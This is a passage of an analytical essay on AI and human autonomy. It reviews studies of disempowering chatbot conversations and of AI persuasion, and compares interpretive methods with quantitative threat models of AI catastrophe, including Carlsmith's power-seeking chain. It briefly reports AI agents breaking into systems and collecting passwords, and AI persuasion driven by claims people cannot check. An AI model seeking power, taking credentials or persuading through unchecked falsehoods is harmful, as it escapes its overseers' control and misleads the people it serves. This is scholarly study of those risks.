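The review recommends several layers of safeguards, comparing them with the vaccines, masks and hand-washing that together hold back an infection. It acknowledges that these layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks, in which it includes the loss of autonomy. For example, a filter can stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, but it can't detect when a student has come to rely on the chatbot too much for writing essays.

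### What people ask Claude to decide

*Who's in Charge?* comes closest to measuring people's control over their own choices. It opens with Kierkegaard's remark that losing one's self "can occur very quietly in the world". The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, conversations in which users left moral judgements to Claude, and conversations in which users let it make decisions or write messages that ought to express their own values.

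The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or does next. They had Claude rate each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe ratings were rare, and the most common, for risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Claude rated at least one kind moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

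In some of the worst cases, people repeatedly asked Claude to write romantic messages and say how many hours to wait before sending them, and they changed little or nothing in what it wrote. Some later regretted this and told Claude "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. The true figures are probably higher, because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice.

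In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but not when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief, probably because they had not noticed. This is a small, measurable example of the kind of loss Heidegger feared, one that people could not notice.

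These ratings matter because companies use human preferences to train their models. The researchers tested one preference model used in this training on 360 artificial prompts and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers. It was therefore less harmful than the users' ratings might suggest, but it did little to protect users.

The problem seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. By then, more of the rated conversations were about personal matters, but the problem also became more common within those conversations. The people rating conversations may also have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, complaints about mistakes become rarer, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample.

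The study examined conversations rather than people, so it could not follow anyone over time. In the test of Claude's accuracy as a rater, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because it accepts "severe" where a person chose "moderate". There is also no human comparison. For example, nobody knows how often people regret asking their friends what to text back.

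The harm may reach people who have never used a chatbot. In a 2023 study that *PAUSE* summarises, AI made email replies more polished and positive, but recipients who suspected AI involvement trusted the sender less. A widow who receives a beautiful condolence letter may now wonder whether her friend wrote it, even if the friend spent all evening on it.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Chatbots can also change people's views when nobody has asked the chatbot to decide anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work, and several of the researchers are at Oxford. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes, and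 rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

The human side included 56 leading debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

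In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than a comparison group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

The AI seems to have won by producing more text in less time. It replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. This result is relevant to Schwarz's worry that the speed of AI leaves people no time to ask whether they can take responsibility.

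Persuasion is not in itself a loss of autonomy, since someone who changes her mind because she has learned a relevant fact is using her judgement. But truth made little difference to how persuasive these conversations were. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was wrong, and false claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as true claims were.

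The effects of a single conversation mostly wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open what repeated conversations would do, and most people who rely on a chatbot talk to it more than once. Participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be harder for an AI to out-persuade.

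The same persuasive ability can also do good. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which chatbots talked people into them. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet themselves did. Vallor would still ask whether people had become better at judging what they read.

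### Which philosophical claims the results bear on

Vallor argues that judgement develops only through practice, and that people who defer to AI stop practising it. The tutoring data support the second claim, since students put in less effort where AI could do the work. The evidence is more mixed on whether people then become less able. The Polish study and the students' later tests suggest a loss, but the Norwegian trial found no lasting one. Spotting polyps is also a very different skill from the moral judgement that Vallor cares about most.

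None of these studies tests Schwarz's fear that the capacity for moral responsibility will shrink from disuse, because none compares people's moral judgement before and after years of relying on software. The nearest result is in a paper by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), which Hackenburg and colleagues cite. According to its title, people defer to AI moral advice, "but not blindly". That describes how people respond to advice now and can't show whether their own judgement is changing.

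Krook expected people to hand over their decisions willingly, and some of Claude's users do. But his argument depends on a later step, in which institutions make it impractical to decide without a machine, and none of these studies examined that step. The studies also give only indirect support to the gradual disempowerment argument, which is about what happens when institutions no longer need people.

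Performance and deference are poor measures of whether someone leads a life of her own. Suppose a woman asks Claude about every important decision for a year, but takes its advice only when she can see how it serves something she cares about. Her brother has never used AI. He became a dentist, married young and bought a house near his parents because they expected it, and he has never asked himself whether he wanted to. Counting how often people consult machines would lead us to worry about the sister, although her brother is the one who drifts along with what others do, as Heidegger put it.

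*Who's in Charge?* tries to avoid this mistake by asking whether people's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgements and actions fit their own values. It therefore does not count the loss of a skill that people can do without, such as navigating by the stars. These criteria are much closer to autonomy than a detection rate is, but a single conversation rarely reveals the user's values.

### A study that would come closer

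Researchers could follow the same people for several years and then take the AI away. They might recruit 3,000 school-leavers about to move to a new city, because people that age make many decisions for the first time. A third, chosen at random, would get an assistant that answers whatever they ask. Another third would get one that first asks what they think, and the rest would agree not to use AI for personal decisions. After two years, everyone would go without AI for six months. With a shorter break, researchers might detect only a habit that fades, as may have happened with the Polish doctors.

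Some tests would measure skills such as finding the flaw in an argument or working out what to say to a friend whose father has died. The more important part would be interviews. Every few months, participants would describe what they care about and explain a recent decision, including the alternatives they considered and what would have changed their minds. The interviewers would not know which group each participant was in. Years later, they would ask whether participants still stood by those decisions.

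A person who stands by a decision may still not have controlled it, because an assistant may have shaped the values they judge it by. A woman whose whole idea of a good dinner came from a food company would approve of every meal. To detect this, researchers could give assistants different leanings on harmless matters, so that some favoured hiking and others museums. Participants would have to agree to this in advance without knowing which leaning they got. If those whose assistants favoured hiking ended up hiking and said they had always loved it, the assistants would have changed their tastes without their noticing. A few hundred participants could instead get a human mentor with the same leanings, to show whether a machine has more influence than a person.

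Such a study would be expensive, and some participants who had promised to avoid AI would use it anyway. Companies would also replace the models several times before the study ended. The hardest problem would be deciding which influences reduce a person's autonomy. Vallor, for example, came to love music because her mother had left a guitar in the house. The interviews could show that an assistant had led someone to love hiking, but not whether its influence had reduced that person's autonomy.

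## Interpretive methods and quantitative threat models compared

If an AI assistant gave someone a love of hiking, further measurement would not settle whether it had reduced her autonomy, because the answer depends on what autonomy is. Humanities scholars approach such questions by interpretation. Researchers who study catastrophic risk more often build threat models, which are explicit accounts of how a harm could come about, and many attach probabilities to the steps. Each group tends to suspect the other of having no method. Risk researchers object that nobody could refute the scholars' readings of novels, while literary scholars regard the probabilities as guesses stated too precisely.

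### How interpretation finds its mistakes

Phenomenology describes an experience from the point of view of the person who has it. Its founder, Edmund Husserl, asked philosophers to set aside theories about what causes the experience, then imagine variations of it to find which features it can't lose without becoming something else. Advice, for example, is still advice whether it comes from a friend or a stranger, and whether it is right or wrong, but if the listener can't refuse it, it has become an order. This distinction is relevant to whether a person who always does what an AI assistant suggests is still taking advice.

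Readers can compare such a description with their own experience, and a good counterexample is enough to change it. Heidegger's account of human existence has faced several. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* argues that his Dasein has no sex, race or parents and never eats, and recommends starting from the lived experience that Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon described. Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, wrote about a white child in France who pointed at him in fear, and how this changed his sense of his own body. Heidegger's description did not allow for such an experience, but neither philosopher's method could show how many people have it.

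Genealogy traces the history of a concept or belief. It can't refute the belief, as Heffernan's history of the fear of AI showed, but one genealogy can correct another. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Moynihan, a historian, found hundreds of books on the apocalypse but none on the idea of human extinction. For most of history, people assumed that nothing valuable could disappear from the world for good. The idea that humanity might vanish and leave nothing of value behind developed slowly, through many disputes and discoveries. If Moynihan is right, critics who call the fear of extinction an old religious fear in new words have overlooked this history.

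In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods apply close reading to the writing of risk researchers. In the first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, they look at Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity could suddenly die out. He ranked them by probability, with the misuse of nanotechnology at the top and natural pandemics near the bottom, but gave no figures. Schuster and Woods think such a list reads like a government briefing and gives the reader little chance to ask why one item comes before another.

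Schuster and Woods also checked Bostrom's 2013 complaint that the Scopus database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When they searched Scopus in 2020, "human extinction" still produced only 100 results, but "genocide" produced 7,166. JSTOR, which mainly covers the humanities and social sciences, produced 66,809 results for "human extinction". The neglect Bostrom described therefore depended partly on his search terms and choice of database. However, JSTOR searches whole articles, so many of its results probably mention extinction only in passing.

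In an interview for The Good Robot, *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Woods mistakenly said that some people would give AI a one in six chance of driving humanity extinct within the century. Readers can check this against the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives one in six as the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes together and one in ten as the chance of one from AI.

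In a thought experiment, a philosopher changes one feature of an imagined case, keeps the rest the same, and asks whether people judge it differently. In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that would give its user any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. He expected most readers to refuse it, and concluded that people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story, roughly as an experimenter would add a control group. He asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. About half of those who were told nothing about the life outside preferred to stay, so some of the reluctance Nozick expected may be attachment to the life one already has.

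### Fear and vulnerability as methods

Hans Jonas, like Anders a former student of Heidegger, thought that fear could help people discover what they value. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that the effects of technology now reach much further than anyone's knowledge of them. He also thought that people recognise what is bad more easily than what is good, and often learn what matters to them only when they see it in danger. He therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people should picture the distant effects of their actions, let themselves feel appropriate fear, and then ask what they are afraid of losing.

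Suppose someone imagines a parliament that passes whatever laws AI software drafts. The laws are good, but the idea makes her uneasy. She has learned that she wants something from a parliament besides good laws, and she can now try to work out what it is.

Jonas added that when the whole future of humanity is at stake, people should give more weight to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss, because nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's existence. But a decision about AI may have a prophecy of doom on each side. AI might help someone design a germ that kills billions, or might help to find the vaccine that stops a natural one. Jonas's rule gives no way to choose between these fears, and a person who follows it will tend to favour the one that is easier to picture. His method is more useful for finding out what people value than for deciding what they should do.

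The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks the main difficulty is that people do not believe what they already know. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), a title translators render as "enlightened doomsaying", he criticised the usual precautionary approach for treating disaster as a problem of missing information. He recommends regarding the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, looking back on the present from there, and acting to prevent the catastrophe. Anders's parable of the man who mourns tomorrow's dead has the same structure, and Dupuy has often discussed it.

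The paradox is that if the warning works, the disaster was not a fixed part of the future. Dupuy answers that the future must keep an element of accident. His model is nuclear deterrence, which he thinks has worked because leaders saw annihilation as their destiny and a series of near misses kept that destiny believable.

Programmers spent much of the late 1990s repairing computers that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided there had never been a problem. This supports Dupuy's view of how people treat a disaster that did not happen. It does not support his remedy, since the programmers needed only a list of faulty systems and a deadline. Dupuy asks people to hold a belief for the sake of its effects, and a government that did so openly would struggle to regain the public's trust. People who are sure of doom may also give up. Stating a one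 in ten chance would be more honest and would give ample reason to act, although Dupuy could reply that such figures have circulated for years and development has continued.

Mark Coeckelbergh, one of the scholars who compared AI leaders with biblical prophets, proposes studying vulnerability instead. In *Human Being @ Risk* (2013), he thinks of risk as arising between people and the things they depend on. He rejects the views that it is a quantity experts can measure in the world and that it exists only in people's minds. Technology changes what people are vulnerable to without making them invulnerable. A pacemaker protects a woman from her irregular heartbeat but makes her depend on a battery, a manufacturer and a secure radio link. Some transhumanists hope to run their minds on computers, but those minds would still be vulnerable to power cuts.

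Two hospitals may use the same software with the same failure rate, but nurses at one practise working without it every month, while nobody at the other remembers how. A study of the software alone would assign both hospitals the same risk. Coeckelbergh's approach shows the difference between them without requiring the odds of an unprecedented event.

People are vulnerable to almost everything, so a hospital manager choosing between a backup generator and a flood wall needs to know how often the power fails and how often the river rises. Flood engineers already combine the chance of high water with what lies in its path and how badly that would be damaged. Coeckelbergh's objection is fair to studies that ignore how severe the damage would be, but his proposal can't replace estimates of how likely the hazard is.

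### Carlsmith's chain

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known quantitative argument about AI catastrophe, which he circulated in 2021 and revised as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the path to disaster before 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
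| Developers can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in this way and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
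| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The figures are now out of date, because he wrote before ChatGPT and before AI agents broke into other companies' systems, but many people still use the form of the argument. He offered the numbers mainly to state his view clearly and to make disagreement more productive, since a critic who finds 5% absurd has to say which line of the table is wrong.

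Carlsmith knew of two ways a chain like this can mislead. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the result. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, while five give 59%, even if both chains describe the same events. A catastrophe could also happen by a route that skips a step, so he regarded the product as a lower bound for this kind of disaster.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as claims that researchers can investigate, such as whether some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. During the Hugging Face incident, agents collected passwords. This is evidence about one of these claims, that capable systems with unintended goals will seek power, but hardly about the fifth line of the table, which concerns all of humanity.

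The sixth line, unlike the others, is a value judgment. No event between now and 2070 could show whether a permanent loss of power was a catastrophe, because the answer depends on how much people value power over their future. A reader of Arendt and a reader of Bostrom could agree on everything that had happened by 2070 and still give different figures. Carlsmith gives a confident answer, 95%, to the kind of question that interpretive methods are meant to address.

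### What surveys of experts measure

Other researchers ask many people to estimate a single probability. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

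In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One group was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be more probable than the wider event that contains it. No individual gave contradictory answers, since the groups were made up of different people, but the wording evidently had a large effect on the result.

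titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, discusses a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction in the next five years at anything from one in 100 billion to one in ten. The highest answer is ten billion times the lowest. Few people have any feeling for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion, so some of this spread probably reflects unfamiliarity with very small numbers and not disagreement about AI.

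A survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field (2025) is more informative because it covered their reasons. One group of experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any aim gives a system reason to seek power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such terms. Their unfamiliarity with the argument may be a cause of their low concern or a result of it. Either way, the numbers experts give may depend on which description of AI they started from.

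Estimates are also hard to compare because studies define existential catastrophe differently. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* replies to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a survey by Beard and colleagues. The survey counts the collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, while other studies count only extinction. Since a collapse is more likely than the death of everyone, two researchers who agree about every fact could publish very different figures. Ord's one in ten covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so it is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction.

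### Models of smaller disasters

Some recent models estimate harms other than extinction. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI and its partners, contains nine models of cyberattacks, each of which divides an attack into steps. Experts estimate how an AI system's score on hacking tests would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible losses instead of one figure.

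Such estimates still rest on judgement. But cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can compare a model's output with later attacks and find out which step of the model was wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar comparison with COVID-19. Researchers used data on hospital patients in models of the epidemic, and could test those models against the number of deaths. No comparable model connects a laboratory finding about today's AI to a 15% chance of extinction.

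In a comment on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, a doctoral researcher who works on models of AI risk says analysts should first establish at what probability of doom a government would act differently. He argues that people care about this probability mainly because a higher one would justify greater sacrifices to reduce it. If a government would require licences for the most powerful systems at any risk above 1%, a disagreement over whether the risk is 5% or 50% would not affect that decision.

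### Objections to extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough case against using these figures. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for AI existential risk.

An insurer can estimate the chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of species that built superintelligent machines. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact, although none has happened in human history, because physics connects the size of an asteroid with how often one strikes. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI and politics, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement when they estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. People accept such judgements from forecasters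 with good records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a talent for predicting elections is no evidence that someone can predict extinction.

They support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so he calls a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times more likely than it is. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, one common scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that F is better. A forecaster who hugely exaggerates rare dangers can therefore have an excellent record.

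The result depends heavily on the choice of questions. In a tournament of only one-in-a-million events, F would beat G almost immediately, because G would lose a little each time nothing happened. But the organisers would need to know in advance which events were that rare, and skill at predicting freak accidents might not carry over to AI either. The lack of similar past events is therefore the more serious objection.

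Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked some of the tournament's short-term predictions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and AI experts had given 8.6%. In July 2025, two companies announced that their systems had done it. This makes a low estimate of extinction risk from the same people less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

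Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. A ban on the free release of AI models would seriously burden some firms and researchers, and "a forecaster's intuition" is a poor explanation to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as guidance for a private company.

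Schuster and Woods object mainly to how talk of probability affects readers, and less to unreliable numbers. In their view, risk researchers equate rationality with calculation but seldom calculate, and instead use words like "probable" to justify speculating about dystopias and utopias. Schuster and Woods call this a "rhetoric of probability". The phrase describes Bostrom's 2002 list well. It fits Carlsmith less well, because he gives a figure for every step and explains it at length. It is also a little unfair to Ord, since *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes his warning that his figures show only the right order of magnitude.

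*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a mathematical objection that is close to what literary scholars say about language. People with little evidence usually start by giving simpler hypotheses a higher probability. But how simple a hypothesis is depends on the vocabulary used to state it, just as a program may be short in one programming language and long in another. A forecaster whose basic terms include "an agent that pursues a goal" can describe an AI takeover in a sentence. For a forecaster whose basic terms are firms, laws and supply chains, it is simpler to describe a future in which institutions cope imperfectly. The two would come to agree if they had enough observations, but an event that has never happened provides few, so their vocabulary may determine their estimates. Field's two groups of experts seem to be an example of this.

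Defenders of numerical risk estimates have some good replies. Uncertainty counts against low estimates as much as high ones, so a critic who says nobody can know the risk can't then treat it as negligible. A minister who refuses to name a probability still has to set a budget, which will imply one. Governments also make grave decisions on estimates of this kind. Before American forces raided a house in Pakistan in 2011, analysts gave chances from about 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was inside, and the president could not have used data on past raids to determine which analyst was right.

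That example also shows a limit of the reply. The analysts had photographs of the house, records of a courier and years of experience with similar evidence, and they would soon find out whether they were right. Forecasters of extinction have much less to go on. It seems reasonable to use their numbers to find where they disagree, but not to quote a survey's median as though it measured more than the respondents' opinions. Bareis and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a scenario is plausible instead of how probable it is. But plausibility has no agreed scale, so two readers can call a scenario plausible and mean very different things.

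### One danger as a calculation

Suppose a country lets AI systems make public decisions, such as who gets a disability benefit or permission to build a house, and later can't return them to officials. The following figures are invented. The chance that the country delegates these decisions is 0.6. If it does, the chance that its officials lose the skill to make them is 0.5. If both happen, the chance that nobody can reverse the arrangement is 0.3. Multiplying these gives 0.09, the chance that all three happen.

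| | Delegation | Loss of skill | No reversal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central figures | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Each higher by 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Each lower by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.012 |

Two reasonable people could easily differ by 0.2 on each of these questions. If one takes the higher figure each time and the other takes the lower, their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 23.

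Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that averages are misleading when the steps are this uncertain. Suppose the low, middle and high figures for each step are equally likely to be right, independently of the other steps. The average of the 27 possible combinations is still 0.09, but 15 of them are below it, because a few bad combinations pull the average up. In Bates's own calculation, where the uncertainty is far greater, the best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is about 1.6%. Someone who wants to know what sort of world she probably lives in should look at how many combinations are low, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average, because it counts the bad combinations in full.

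The calculation is useful even if nobody trusts the total. If a country could lower only one of the central figures by 0.2, it should lower the chance of no reversal. Lowering that to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.03, while lowering the chance of delegation to 0.4 reduces it only to 0.06. A law requiring ministries to keep a working alternative might therefore do more good than a campaign against the software. If the government had already decided to pass such a law at any risk above 5%, it would not matter whether 0.09 or 0.28 was right.

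The chain also omits the case in which officials keep all their skills but still cannot take the decisions back, because whoever runs the system refuses to give it up. If the chance of that is 0.1 when skills survive, this second route adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.03, and the total rises to 0.12. Carlsmith had this kind of omission in mind when he called his figure a lower bound.

### The same danger as an interpretation

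An interpreter would ask what counts as deciding before accepting the first number. An official might approve 200 of the software's recommendations a day while being free to reject any of them. This country has delegated nothing if delegation means that no person is involved, but if it means that no person thinks about the case, delegation has already happened and its probability is 1. The choice between these meanings changes the total more than most new evidence could, and it can't be settled by surveying experts.

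Phenomenology could help show whether an official who uses decision software still makes any decisions herself. A researcher might ask her to describe the last time she disagreed with the software, what she noticed first and what she did about it. She probably still makes some decisions if she can describe such a case in detail, but probably doesn't if she remembers only pressing a button, whatever authority her contract gives her.

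A close reader would look at the office's letters, where a sentence such as "Your application has been unsuccessful" mentions no decision-maker. Officials wrote sentences like that long before they had AI, so the public may have been used to anonymous decisions for decades. A historian could ask when citizens first got a right to an explanation, and how they won it.

It is harder to say what people would lose if the results improved. Suppose the software makes half as many mistakes as the officials did and answers in a day instead of three months. A woman whose claim it rejects may still want to argue with somebody who could have decided otherwise, and to vote against whoever is responsible. Those wishes would make sense even if she accepted that the decision was correct. She has lost a part in public life that better decisions do not restore, as Arendt would have expected.

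But the next applicant, a man who has had to describe his incontinence to a series of bored caseworkers, may be glad to tell a machine instead. An interpreter who spoke only to the woman would mistake her experience for everyone's, as Beauvoir and Fanon thought earlier philosophers had done with their own. "Better outcomes" can also include sparing him humiliation, which a count of wrong decisions would not include.

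The phrase "cannot take them back" is also ambiguous. The country may be unable to take them back because nobody knows how, because someone in power refuses, or because the public no longer wants to. In the last case the only obstacle is the public's contentment, which, according to Winner's idea of reverse adaptation, the system itself may have produced. A single figure of 0.3 covers all three cases. Training would help with the first and a constitution with the second, but it is unclear whether anyone should try to prevent the third.

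### How one method could correct the other

A model can include only variables that somebody has thought of. The example model omits the applicants' dignity, so a policy that improved it would seem to achieve nothing. The model's first step also does not distinguish between an official who signs without reading and the absence of any official. Interpretation can identify missing variables and separate events that a model groups under one term.

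A story usually becomes more convincing as its author adds detail, though each detail makes it less probable. Interpretive accounts have this weakness, and multiplying probabilities exposes it. Krook's argument that people will lose their autonomy to a benevolent AI runs through several stages, and each is easy to imagine after the one before. If there were four stages, and each had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have only a 24% chance. Krook could accept that and still think the danger deserved attention, but he could no longer write as if the last stage followed from the first. Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" has more than four components, though the absence of some would not save her imaginary society.

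Interpreters also tend not to say how common the behaviour they describe is. Vallor's readers may recognise themselves in her description of people who let machines think for them, and a critic who has met one such person may recognise the description too. The study of Claude's users found severe signs of disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Vallor's description can still be accurate, but this finding helps to show whom it describes.

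Both methods could contribute to a yearly drill in which one region switches off its decision software for a month. Beforehand, philosophers, lawyers and benefit applicants would agree on what counts as making a decision. During the month, researchers would count how many cases officials handled and how many they got wrong, and would interview officials and applicants about what had changed. If officials coped well, the figure of 0.5 for lost skill would be too high. If a minister cancelled the drill every year because it was inconvenient, the figure of 0.3 for no reversal would probably be too low. If applicants noticed no change, researchers would have to find out whether the software had been treating them as well as officials did, or whether officials had long been treating them impersonally.
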